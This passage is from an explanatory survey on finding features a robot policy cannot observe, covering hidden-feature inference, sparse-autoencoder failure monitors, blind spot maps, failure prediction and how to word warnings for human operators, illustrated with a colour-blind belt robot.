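Take the belt robot with its two actions, and suppose that the observer begins with a probability of 0.1 that colour is hidden. The robot then collects a red object. If it acts at random 10% of the time, half of those random actions are "collect". A robot that is blind to colour and assumes green therefore collects a red object with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, while a robot that sees colour does so with probability 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the probability that colour is hidden is now

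(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68.

A second red object in the collection bin raises it to about 0.98. The conclusion depends heavily on how much noise the observer expects:

| Share of random actions | Chance of collecting a red object if blind to colour | Chance if colour is visible | Probability that colour is hidden, after one red object | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |
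| 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

An observer who expects almost perfect execution will be 96% sure that the robot is colour-blind after it collects one red object, but an observer who expects a lot of noise will still have serious doubts after it collects two. A red object that the robot leaves alone is equally strong evidence against colour-blindness, so it cancels one that the robot collected.

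Both hypotheses predict that the robot will collect green objects, so collecting them is not direct evidence about whether it can see colour. It can still help the observer estimate the noise level when that is unknown. Suppose the observer thinks that 10% and 40% noise are equally likely. After the robot collects two red objects, the probability that colour is hidden from it is 0.80. If the robot has also collected 20 green objects without missing one, 40% noise becomes very unlikely, and the probability rises to 0.96. Records of the robot's successes are therefore worth keeping along with its failures.

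### A gridworld and a kitchen

Ramakrishnan and colleagues first tried GEM on a simulated agent whose task resembles the belt robot's. The agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid containing one object, and had to collect the object if it was green and avoid it if it was red. It could not distinguish the colours, behaved as if every object was green and acted at random 10% of the time. Three features give eight possible vectors. From 100 data points, GEM assigned a probability of 70% to the true vector, in which only colour is hidden.

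The noise estimate was poor. The most probable value was 40%, the highest the researchers allowed. Their explanation is that a noisier agent could have produced almost any set of actions, so high noise fits the data easily. They suggest using prior knowledge to keep the estimate down.

They then tested whether estimating noise was worthwhile by comparing GEM with a version that fixed it at 1%. When the agent acted at random 30% of the time, the fixed version treated the random actions as signs of further hidden features, while the full model recovered the true vector. The fixed version failed because a single slip looks like strong evidence at 1% noise, as the first row of the table shows. Underestimating noise leads the observer to false conclusions, while overestimating it mainly means the observer takes longer to reach one.

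GEM also estimates the assumptions behind the agent's actions. In the gridworld, the agent's actions matched those of a correct policy for a green object with about 80% probability. GEM cannot distinguish between an agent that acts each time as if the object has an 80% chance of being green and one that acts as if it is green eight times out of ten and red the other two.

In the second study, human participants had two minutes to learn a menu of three dishes, then made 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen, with a one-minute look at the menu after every five. Some recipes called for salt or sugar, and the researchers had left nothing to distinguish the two. Of the 2,420 recorded actions, about 24% were wrong. Mix-ups of salt and sugar made up 7.23% of all actions and other mistakes 16.78%, so most errors were unrelated to the hidden difference between salt and sugar.

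GEM had to infer, separately for each participant, which of 14 kitchen locations held an ingredient that the person could not identify. The researchers allowed at most three such locations, which leaves 470 possible answers. GEM chose the correct answer, exactly the salt and sugar locations, about 30% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a random guess. The version with noise fixed at 1% again did very badly, and a version given the approximate noise level in advance did about as well as GEM. As expected, GEM also estimated that people were most likely to assume that the salt's location held sugar.

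A 30% success rate is impressive given the number of alternatives, but GEM's best estimate was still at least partly wrong for most participants. On a real policy, its output is best treated as a short list of features to test.

### What the observer has to know

GEM needs a list of candidate features, the correct policy, and recorded situations in which the hidden feature changes the right action. The first two are realistic when, for example, an AI pilot with a limited view trains in a simulator while a human observer can see every variable. They are less realistic in a hospital, where doctors may disagree about the right treatment. An error in the supposedly correct policy can look like a hidden feature. If the factory has started accepting red objects and nobody has told the observer, a robot with perfect colour vision that collects them will look colour-blind.

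More data helps only if it includes situations where the hypotheses predict different actions. A week of green objects leaves the probability at 0.1. Correlated features create a similar problem. If every red object comes in a round box and every green one in a square box, a robot that sees colour and a robot that sees only the box's shape can take the same action every time. The data are then equally probable under both hypotheses and do not change their relative probability. Someone has to break the correlation, for example by putting a red object in a square box, to tell the two hypotheses apart.

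Sometimes no record of a policy's actions can show which feature it cannot see. For example, if an object is dangerous only when it is both red and heavy, a robot that assumes everything is green and a robot that assumes everything is light will both collect every object on the belt, although a colour sensor would help only the first robot.

GEM cannot identify a feature that is missing from the observer's list. An observer whose list omits colour has the same limitation as the robot, so the best policy the observer can write down is to collect everything. The robot already does this, so GEM detects no errors. If the observer learns the right actions from another source, such as an inspector at the end of the belt, GEM can still only attribute the robot's errors to noise or to a listed feature that tends to occur with red.

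In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem with the roles reversed, where a robot tries to interpret a person. In their example, someone pushes a robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's list of things people might care about does not include height above the table. Ordinary Bayesian inference only compares the hypotheses on the list, so it would settle on a wrong one. Their method also estimates a number β, which measures how closely the person's behaviour fits the hypotheses. Her actions look random at β = 0 and closer to perfect choices as β rises. If β is low for every hypothesis, the list is probably missing something.

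*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a follow-up, puts this into practice. When the estimate of β falls below a threshold, the robot stops adjusting the importance of its existing features and starts learning a new one from the person.

A high noise estimate in GEM could serve as the same kind of warning, but the observer should be cautious, because the gridworld estimate was four times too high even though the list was complete. Bobu and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that a robot may mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise, especially if it has many hypotheses and one of them happens to fit. It helps to look at the errors that GEM attributed to noise. Random slips should be spread fairly evenly, so if most of these errors happen in the late afternoon, the observer should ask what changes then.

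GEM's yes-or-no mask and its use of implicit states are simplifications too. A feature can be partly visible, like an object in a dim corner, and an actor may not assume any particular value for a feature it can't see. A driver who slows down at a blind bend is acting differently from how she would if she knew the road was empty or knew a lorry was coming, and GEM would probably treat her caution as noise. Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a variant that directly learns how the actor responds to the masked observation, but it has many more unknowns to estimate, and they leave it for future work.

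*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) deals with graded uncertainty. Its method estimates how noisy an agent's senses are, separately from how unsteady its movements are and which costs it is trying to avoid. These are easy to confuse, because an agent that takes a detour to get a better view may have poor sight or may not mind the extra distance. The method uses only the recorded path and tracks what the agent could have believed at each point along it. To get this finer estimate, the researchers have to specify in advance the mathematical form of the agent's costs, of the physics and of how the agent updates its beliefs.

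### Ranking the concepts behind an alarm

All of these methods use behaviour alone, so they cannot establish whether a policy is unable to observe a feature or behaves the same way for another reason. The three belt robots all collect red objects, so GEM would give them the same vector, even though only the one with the black-and-white camera cannot observe colour. An investigator with access to the network can look for the difference inside it.

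In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) present MIND, a method for policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each step, one layer of such a policy produces vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which has a clear meaning alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few patterns in a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features, but they are patterns of activity inside the policy, not features of the situation. For OpenVLA, one of the policies tested, the dictionary has 16,384 patterns, of which about 50 are active at a time.

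MIND names these patterns from a fixed list of concepts. Some concepts describe the state of the task, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe a decision, such as "gripper closing next". A pattern gets a name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the pattern is active, and the name must pass the same test on episodes not used to choose it.

While the robot runs, MIND records whether each named pattern, or concept, is active, how much of the recent past it was active for, and how often it has switched on and off. It then calculates a failure score, which in the simplest version is a weighted sum of these numbers. If z is the list of numbers, w the weights and z̄ the average of z during successful attempts, the score exceeds its average for successful attempts by Σⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ). MIND adds up each concept's terms to get its contribution to this difference, then ranks the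 concepts by contribution. A language model writes a short note from the top-ranked concepts.

In one failed attempt to pick up a black bowl, the alarm came 32 steps after the attempt went wrong. The inactivity of patterns that are active in every ordinary frame accounted for 32% of the evidence, the decision to close the gripper for 30%, and a forward movement for 13%. No pattern for "bowl grasped" had ever become active. According to the note, the policy had repeatedly decided to close its gripper, but the gripper had not stayed closed.

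MIND was better at detecting failures than at identifying their type. On π0.5 in simulation, it caught 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A monitor using all of the layer's activity caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. Their AUROC (the chance that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one) was nearly the same, at 0.991 for MIND and 0.988 for the other monitor. But MIND's notes gave the correct type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about the same as a simple rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which lacks the stages that distinguish one type of failure from another.

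On a physical robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, MIND caught 8 of 11 failures and gave one false alarm in 8 successes. This was the best of several versions that the researchers had specified in advance, so the result somewhat overstates MIND's performance. The main version could not be reliably distinguished from chance, possibly because the operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left little of the failure to analyse. The researchers could establish the type of 8 failures, and the notes identified 3 of these correctly. In a second task, stacking cups, the notes identified 4 of 10 failures correctly but described only one or two of the 8 successes as normal.

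Naming a pattern also doesn't show how the policy uses it. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues forced single patterns to a high value while the robot moved. In OpenVLA, this pushed the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts. In π0.5, a pattern pushed the arm opposite to the direction its name suggested.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, instead switched off patterns whose activity changed at key moments in the arm's movement. Switching these off one at a time cut OpenVLA's average success from 68.0% to 48.8%, while switching off randomly chosen patterns made no real difference. In π0.5, the effect depended on where the patterns were. Success stayed above 94% when they were in the part of the network that processes images and words, but fell almost to zero in most cases when they were in the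 part that generates movements. Such a large drop shows that a pattern is important, but an investigator can learn little from it about which fact the pattern represents.

### Why "not represented" differs from "not observed"

If the pattern for a concept never becomes active, MIND reports that the policy did not represent that concept. The policy may have been unable to see what the concept refers to, but there are several other explanations.

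The simplest explanation for an inactive pattern is that there was nothing to represent. If the gripper never grasped the bowl, the pattern for "bowl grasped" should be inactive.

The dictionary may also fail to isolate a concept that the network does contain, so a concept without a named pattern may still be present. At the point in the network where MIND searched, it found reliable names for 11 state concepts and three decisions on the physical robot's stove task, but for only five state concepts and one decision on the cup task. Yet linear probes found every concept on the researchers' list in both main parts of the network.

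The information may also reach the policy and then get lost inside it. Ahmed and colleagues showed this with an untrained copy of π0.5 that received the same images and joint readings as the trained one. Probes could still recover the stove task's concepts fairly well from the part that processes images and words, with a median AUROC of 0.87. In the part that generates movements, the probes did no better than chance (0.51), whereas after training they scored at least 0.997.

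Trained encoders also lose information. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pairs of images that a widely used image encoder, CLIP, represents almost identically (similarity above 0.95) while another encoder, DINOv2, represents them very differently (below 0.6). These pairs help identify a missing feature because a person can look at the two images and name the difference without first listing candidate features. However, the search can only find differences that DINOv2 preserves.

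Conversely, a policy may not use what its network represents, as Jiang and colleagues showed. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in all five instruction-following policies they tested. But with a blank instruction, one of these policies, OpenVLA-OFT, still completed 96% of its attempts on tasks where the scene made the goal obvious. Where the scene left the goal open, a blank instruction reduced its success from 98% to 12%. An investigator who tested only the first kind of task would not have discovered that the policy can use the instruction.

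Correlated features are also a problem inside the network. In training data, an object and its usual location nearly always go together, so a pattern of activity that seems to stand for "the block" may stand for a place on the table. Grant and colleagues argue that adjusting a single pattern cannot separate the two. Instead, they recorded the internal activity of a physical robot's policy during a task, moved the object 10 to 15 cm, and fed the recorded activity back into the later layers that generate movement. The arm went to the old location in all 50 trials, whereas with its normal activity the policy went to the object's new position. The recorded activity in those layers therefore carried a location, not the object's identity.

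Only comparing the policy's raw inputs can establish that a feature is unobserved. GEM and MIND can both suggest which feature to test first, but neither identifies the situations in which the feature's absence will cause errors.

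## Predicting where the missing information will cause errors

The belt robot handles most objects correctly even though it can't see colour, so knowing about this limitation doesn't tell its operator when to step in. In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried to predict where a policy's missing information would lead to errors, so that the policy could ask for help there and work alone elsewhere. Their method learns a blind spot map, which gives the probability that each observation is a blind spot.

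### One bad outcome is proof, many good ones are not

The definition starts from an oracle's judgement. Let A(s, a) be 0 if action a is acceptable in the real situation s, and 1 if it is not. An observation o is a blind spot of the policy π, written B(o) = 1, if

A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one real situation s that produces o.

Otherwise B(o) = 0. The original paper states this for simulator states. The longer journal version, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), restates it for observations, which is the form used here.

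Because the definition requires only "at least one" unacceptable case, a single rejection by the oracle is enough to show that an observation o is a blind spot, however often the same action worked before. A hundred acceptances don't rule out a blind spot, since the action may still be unacceptable in another situation that looks the same. Suppose the action is unacceptable in one of every hundred situations that produce o. The chance that the oracle accepts it a hundred times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes about 300 judgements to have a 95% chance of at least one rejection.

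The definition also does not account for how often the action fails. An observation counts as a blind spot whether the policy errs there once in a thousand times or half the time. A perfect map of blind spots could therefore flag nearly every observation, and an operator would still need to know how often the errors occur and how serious they are to decide where help is worthwhile.

### Collecting and combining the oracle's labels

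The oracle can give corrections or demonstrations. With corrections, the oracle watches the policy act and stops it whenever it chooses an unacceptable action. With demonstrations, the oracle does the task, and the software compares each of the oracle's actions with what the policy would have done. Demonstrations are usually easier to get, but a mismatch is only weak evidence of a blind spot, because two different actions may both be acceptable. The researchers therefore also tried reviewed demonstrations, in which the oracle judges the policy's action in each mismatch.

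One observation may collect several conflicting labels. To combine them, the method uses the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which dates from 1979 and estimates how error-prone a set of labels is without knowing the right answers. Here it estimates α, the share of observations that are blind spots, q, the rate of "unacceptable" labels at blind spots, and r, the rate of such labels at safe observations. If k of an observation's n labels are "unacceptable", the probability that it is a blind spot is

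α qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [α qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − α) rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

The algorithm first sets each observation's probability of being a blind spot to its share of "unacceptable" labels. It then calculates α, q and r from those probabilities, recalculates the probabilities from α, q and r, and repeats both steps until the values converge.

With corrections, a safe observation never receives an "unacceptable" label, so the researchers fix r at zero. A single "unacceptable" label therefore raises the probability to 1. Mismatches in demonstrations are less decisive. If α is 0.2, q is 0.3 and r is 0.1, one mismatch in five labels gives a probability of 22%, two give 51% and three give 80%.

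A weakness of this approach is that it uses the same q for every blind spot. With α and q as above and r at zero, ten acceptable labels in a row reduce the probability of a blind spot to 0.7%. But if the action fails only once in a hundred times at a blind spot, ten acceptable labels in a row are to be expected. The algorithm will therefore tend to underestimate the probability of blind spots where failures are rare.

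### From labels to requests for help

The labels cover only observations that came up during data collection. To label other observations, the researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Blind spots are usually rare, so a classifier could be right most of the time by labeling every observation safe. The researchers therefore repeated the blind-spot examples until both classes were equally common.

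This repetition inflates the predicted probabilities. To compensate, the researchers set aside 30% of the data and chose a threshold that flagged the same share of observations there as in the training data. Whenever the predicted probability exceeds the threshold during a run, the policy queries the oracle for the best action, takes it, and then goes back to choosing its own actions. The method gives missed blind spots and unnecessary queries equal weight. If a crash is much worse than an unnecessary query, as it usually is, the threshold should be lower.

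### Two games and a simulated oracle

The first test used a version of the game Catcher, in which a paddle moves along the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit. During training, all the fruit was good. In the altered game that stood in for the real world, some of the fruit on the right-hand side was bad, and the agent lost 100 points for being directly under it. The agent observed only its own position and the fruit's.

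The second test used FlappyBird, in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. The agent had learned to fly high and swoop down when necessary. In the altered game, some pipes were copper, and the agent lost 100 points for flying high near them, but it could not observe what a pipe was made of.

The oracle was also a program, and it had access to the missing feature. Its strict version accepted only the best action, while its lenient version rejected only the worst 5% of possible mistakes in Catcher and the worst 30% in FlappyBird. The table gives F1 scores for unlabeled observations. F1 combines the share of flagged observations that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1.

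| Source of labels, or rule for asking | Catcher F1, strict oracle | Catcher F1, lenient oracle | FlappyBird reward, lenient oracle | Steps with a request, FlappyBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements at random situations | 0.994 | 0.700 | – | – |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 | −186 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.453 | 0.152 | −373 | 5% |
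| Never ask | – | – | −316 | 0% |
| Always ask | – | – | 13 | 100% |

In FlappyBird, requesting corrections on only 14% of steps closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did not compare this with asking on a random 14% of steps, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from asking at the right moments.

Random judgements gave the best map, but they would be hard to collect in practice, since an oracle would have to judge unrelated situations. Real feedback comes from whole runs of the task, and whoever is in control determines which situations come up. A good Catcher player stays away from bad fruit, so demonstrations show almost nothing about being near it. Corrections, by contrast, start from the situations the policy itself would reach.

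Surprisingly, reviewing the demonstrations made the agent perform worse. When the agent is far from a bad fruit, moving towards it is a small mistake that the lenient oracle accepts, so the review removed the warnings there. The agent then moved towards the fruit and reached positions for which it had no data. Without the review, it treated every mismatch as a danger, asked for help early and never got that close. Reviewing also hurt performance in FlappyBird, where an agent trained on reviewed demonstrations rarely asked for help and did worse than one that never asked.

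These are early results on tiny problems. The agent observed three numbers in Catcher and five in FlappyBird, and no human operator took part. In the journal version, the researchers list tests with real users as future work and point out that people react with a delay, so a correction may arrive after the action it refers to.

### When better labels lead to worse decisions

Corrections also leave a gap, because a careful oracle intervenes before the policy reaches the most dangerous positions, so those positions never get a label. If the agent later starts a game close to a bad fruit, the map has no information about that position. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues addressed this by estimating where each rejected action would have led and labeling the next few positions "unacceptable" as well. In Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the agent run uncorrected during data collection,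 which would be dangerous in reality. However, the method may also label some safe positions "unacceptable".

They also replaced the perfect demonstrator in Catcher with one that chose any acceptable action at random. After 50,000 labels, the Dawid-Skene step classified 92.9% of observations correctly, compared with 47.7% with the perfect demonstrator. Yet the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The new map was much better at ranking observations by risk, but the algorithm had underestimated how common blind spots were, which raised the threshold. The agent therefore made requests on only 15.4% of steps, down from 28.8%, which was too few to benefit from the better ranking.

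The researchers got better results by combining the two kinds of data, using a third of the labels on perfect demonstrations to estimate how common blind spots were and the rest on varied ones to learn where the blind spots were. A developer who uses such a map of blind spots should therefore check the threshold separately from the classifier's accuracy, preferably by measuring how the whole system performs with its helper.

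### When nothing observed goes with the missing feature

The classifier can only use what the policy observes, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues had to assume that blind spots correlate with observable features. A car that can't recognize ambulances may still detect large white vehicles, and could ask for help near all of them, including vans. In Catcher, the agent observed each fruit's position, and the researchers created such a correlation by making bad fruit fall only on the right.

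The belt robot shows how much this matters. Suppose the robot collects everything by default, and asking a person about an object's colour costs 0.3. As before, one supplier's goods are 95% green and the other's are 65% green. The table gives the average earnings per object.

| Objects the robot asks about | Suppliers' boxes differ in shape | All boxes look the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
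| Half | 0.575 (second supplier only) | 0.35 (chosen at random) |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the two suppliers' boxes look different, the best of these options is to ask only about the second supplier's goods. To choose it, the robot needs the frequencies as well as the map, because both suppliers sometimes send red objects, which makes both kinds of box blind spots. If all the boxes look the same, the robot has only one observation, and the first rejected red object proves that this observation is a blind spot. The map is then correct but doesn't help the robot choose which objects to ask about.

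The robot could ask about everything on the belt, but a car can't do the same for a hidden hazard that appears once in ten thousand kilometres and looks to the car like ordinary road. More labels or a better classifier wouldn't help. Only another sensor, or a person who can see the hazard, can warn the car.

*RAFAIL* (2026) describes a robot arm whose policy acts on a point cloud (a set of measured positions in three-dimensional space) and readings of the arm's posture. A separate failure detector also receives camera images, so it could detect something that shows up in the images but not in the policy's input. The detector indicates that an attempt is probably failing, but a person would still have to find out whether missing information was the reason.

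Sometimes missing information leaves a visible gap, as when a lorry blocks the view and something may be behind it. *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue* (2026) describes software that examines a car's front camera view for areas hidden behind other vehicles, rates how much each one matters for driving, and asks another car what is there. In one real scene, a car was waiting to turn left, but an oncoming vehicle that was also turning blocked its view. The waiting car turned once it had confirmation that the hidden area was empty. Other missing information leaves no sign in the input, such as the colour missing from a black-and-white image.

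### When the helper has gaps too

In the 2018 experiments, the agent's helper was always right. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), both the agent and the helper have blind spots. In the paper's driving simulation, the agent handles cars and trucks well on a three-lane motorway but has never encountered an ambulance. The helper, a simulated human, can handle ambulances but not trucks.

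The method first infers from the helper's demonstrations which features the agent has wrongly ignored. It then trains two maps, one of the agent's blind spots and one of the helper's. The agent or the helper takes control, depending on which has the lower predicted risk, and the agent keeps control in a tie. In driving and a version of Catcher, the method earned almost as much reward as the best possible hand-off rule and much more than either the agent or the helper acting alone.

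Feature selection was essential. The trees were green in the agent's training world and red in the real one, which makes no difference to driving. When the researchers skipped feature selection, the map flagged scenes with red trees as risky, and since every scene had red trees, the agent handed over control all the time.

The agent in this study could perceive ambulances but had learned to disregard them, like the belt robot whose network registers colour without using it. The blind spot map could therefore use the feature the agent had ignored, but its performance depends on the quality of that feature. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that if a detector picked up 30% of ambulances, the agent would hand over control only in those cases. The method also doesn't cover situations that are blind spots for both the agent and the human, where a hand-off wouldn't help.

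### Failure prediction for current robot policies

Counting labels for each observation worked in games with a few numbers as input. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so recent research predicts robots' failures in other ways. Most of these methods can predict that a failure is likely but can't identify missing information as the cause.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm when a robot's observations look unlike familiar ones and its proposed actions are also highly uncertain. Requiring both signs reduces false alarms, and FIPER still predicted 91% of failures in its tests. This supports the view that many failures begin in unfamiliar situations. But observations can look familiar even when they lack information the robot needs. To the colour-blind robot, a red object looks like thousands it has already collected, so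 neither sign would appear.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) presents a method that does allow for indistinguishable states. It uses a short series of recent images to estimate the probability that the system will be safe a given number of steps later, and it bounds the error of that estimate. If 99 of every 100 situations that look the same turn out safe, the correct estimate is 99% for all of them, including the one that turns out unsafe. The estimate could help an operator decide how closely to watch the system, but not when to intervene.

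*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors for inconsistent behaviour and stalled progress, and traces failures to the training demonstrations that most influenced them. This tracing identifies data rather than missing inputs, but it might still lead an investigator to a missing input, for instance if the influential demonstrations came from operators who had a better view than the robot.

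*ROBOGATE* (2026) comes closer to mapping the missing information. It varies eight properties of a simulated pick-and-place task, including friction, mass and how far an object's centre of mass is from its middle, and records where a policy fails. A camera can't measure these three properties directly, so if failures cluster among heavy objects, mass may be the information the policy lacks. But heavy objects may also be too difficult for the gripper even if the policy knows their mass. Retraining the policy with mass as an added input could separate the two explanations.

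In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) provide the clearest case for attributing failures to missing information. They studied safety filters, which override a robot's planned action when a learned model predicts danger. In one task, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when it had both an ordinary and a thermal camera, but failed in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone.

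To measure what each camera contributes, the researchers estimate how much of the uncertainty about a safety label its images remove. If Y is the label ("safe" or "unsafe"), X the observation and H the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, the score is

1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y).

The score ranges from 0, when the observation gives no information about safety, to 1, when it fully determines safety. The belt robot's black-and-white camera would score 0 on whether an object is red, and the shape of the suppliers' boxes would score about 0.15. For the wax, the ordinary camera scored 0.221 and the thermal camera 0.801. Their accuracies were much closer, at 87.0% and 96.9%, because a classifier can be right most of the time when one label is much more common than the other.

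A second task shows why testing whether a policy can recognise a failure isn't enough. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. An ordinary camera, which scored 0.962, shows a spill clearly once it has happened but can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once. Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap, since the present danger is hard to see, and the rice problem a prediction gap.

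The comparison between sensors is good evidence that missing information caused these failures. The score alone would not be good evidence, because the researchers calculate it from an encoder's output, which may lack something the camera recorded. The score also covers a whole task, so it doesn't show when the robot will go wrong.

Kim and colleagues also tried to make robots safer when only the ordinary camera is available. For the wax, they used thermal images during training so the model could learn which visible signs, such as melting, accompany heat. For the rice, they adjusted how readily the controller intervenes based on how well its model predicts failures. Both measures improved safety but made the robot more cautious, so it will sometimes hold back when there is no danger.

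## Writing the explanation and choosing when to show it

A developer may know that the belt robot cannot detect colour and will therefore collect red objects, but the person standing at the belt needs to know when to step in and what to do. The explanation has to be worded carefully, because a true statement about the robot can still be nearly useless to her.

### The parts of a usable explanation

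An observational-limit explanation needs six parts. The table shows each part for the belt robot and for the car in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' ambulance example.

| Part | Belt robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved feature | The object's colour | Whether an ambulance is nearby |
| Implicit assumption | Every object is green | There is no ambulance |
| Situation in which it matters | A red object is on the belt | An ambulance approaches |
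| Error to expect | The arm collects the object | The car keeps driving |
| Cue for the operator | The red colour | A siren or flashing lights |
| Action | Take the object off the belt | Take over and pull to the side |

For the robot, the operator's instructions could read:

> The robot's camera is black and white, so the robot cannot tell red objects from green ones. It treats every object as green, so it will also pick up the red ones, about one in five. If you see a red object, take it off the belt before it reaches the arm.

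If the explanation were only a list of inputs, such as "monochrome camera, arm joint angles", the operator would have to work out for herself that colour is missing and that it matters. She couldn't work out from the list that the robot will collect red objects. If red objects were common enough, the same robot with the same inputs would refuse everything, and she would have to retrieve the green ones. She also needs the implicit assumption to know which error to expect.

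"The system may make mistakes" is also true, but it gives her no reason to treat one object differently from another. Suppose she learns only that the robot is wrong about one object in five, and she takes a fifth of the objects off the belt at random. Average earnings fall from 0.2 to 0.16 per object. If she takes off the red ones instead, earnings rise to 0.8, minus the cost of her time.

The cue and the action matter because an operator can understand a limitation and still not know what to do about it. In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) found that explanations that conveyed a limitation but not what to do about it did no better than no explanation.

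Sometimes the operator has no cue either. Someone watching Kim and colleagues' pan of wax sees roughly what the ordinary camera records, so she can't follow "lift the pan if the wax gets too hot" without a thermometer. The explanation would have to include an instrument to check or a cautious rule, such as lifting the pan after a fixed time. If neither is available, better wording won't help, and the robot needs another sensor.

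### A general briefing or a message for each case

A briefing before the work starts gives the operator time to read, ask questions and practise. It also covers failures that nothing in the policy's input would reveal. But she has to remember it, perhaps for months before the first ambulance appears. It may also reassure her too much. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which explaining a machine's errors, even beforehand, worked rather like an excuse and led people to trust an unreliable system more.

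A message shown in each case doesn't rely on the driver's memory, but something has to trigger it. The car's own input can't trigger it near an ambulance, so the trigger has to come from another sensor, another person or a proxy. If another sensor can detect ambulances reliably, connecting that sensor to the policy is usually better than connecting it to a warning light.

A proxy can work fairly well. In the version of the belt with two suppliers, 5% of the first supplier's objects are red and 35% of the second's. Suppose the robot still collects everything, and a lamp lights up whenever one of the second supplier's boxes arrives. The lamp is on for half of all objects, including 87.5% of the red ones. If the operator checks colour only when the lamp is on, average earnings rise from 0.2 to 0.725. But she may come to treat an unlit lamp as a sign of safety and miss the remaining eighth of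 the red objects. She therefore needs the briefing too, including the fact that the lamp responds to the box, not the colour.

A message that appears during the task has to be short. "Red object? Take it off" is enough for someone who already knows about the camera. A driver who has two seconds to take over can't read a paragraph about training data, and trying to would take her eyes off the road.

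### Explaining a failure afterwards

An explanation shown after a failure comes too late to prevent it, but the operator has a concrete case to examine and a reason to pay attention. She also knows the fact the policy lacked, and knowing it can make a sensible decision look foolish.

*Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) gives a simulated example in which a robot searches a grid for a target whose location it doesn't know. The robot can also collect a small reward at a place of interest. After it finds the target, a user may ask why it didn't visit the place of interest and then go straight to the target. In that run, the user's route would have earned about 334 points, compared with the robot's 270. But averaged over everywhere the target might have been, the robot's policy does better. It scores 0.731 and the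 user's route 0.296 on a measure of how often each plan finds the target, with more weight given to finding it early. An explanation written afterwards should therefore separate what the policy could have known when it acted from what was learned later.

Another approach is to show the user what would have had to be different for the policy to act as she wanted. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, do this for an agent that has learned a world model, a network that predicts how the environment changes after each action. They train a second network that takes the outcome the user wanted and the action that leads to it, and predicts the earlier situation in which the agent would have chosen that action. The user sees a picture of that situation beside what really happened.

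In their test environment, a game about making coffee from fictional ingredients, the agent fails after the researchers move, block or remove an object. If the picture shows the object in its old place, a user who can't retrain the agent can still put the object back. Singh and colleagues report that such pictures improved people's understanding of the policy. However, the backward network learns from the agent's own images, so it can't display a feature missing from those images. If it were trained on the belt robot's black-and-white images, it could draw objects only in shades of grey, even if the real objects were red. The method therefore suits changes that the agent can observe but that were absent from its training.

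### Text, highlighted fields or a picture of the sensor's range

Text can state a condition and an action, and it works for features such as colour or weight that have no position in space. It is slow to read, so it suits briefings better than emergencies.

Highlighting missing fields suits work with records and software. A coding assistant's screen could list the facts it received and add a row reading "Changes by other teams: not received", so the user would notice the gap while checking the assistant's work. Blank rows can draw attention to things that don't matter, so the developer should highlight only gaps that could change which action is right. A milder version is to prompt users to think about what the system lacks, which researchers have tried with people who estimate house prices.

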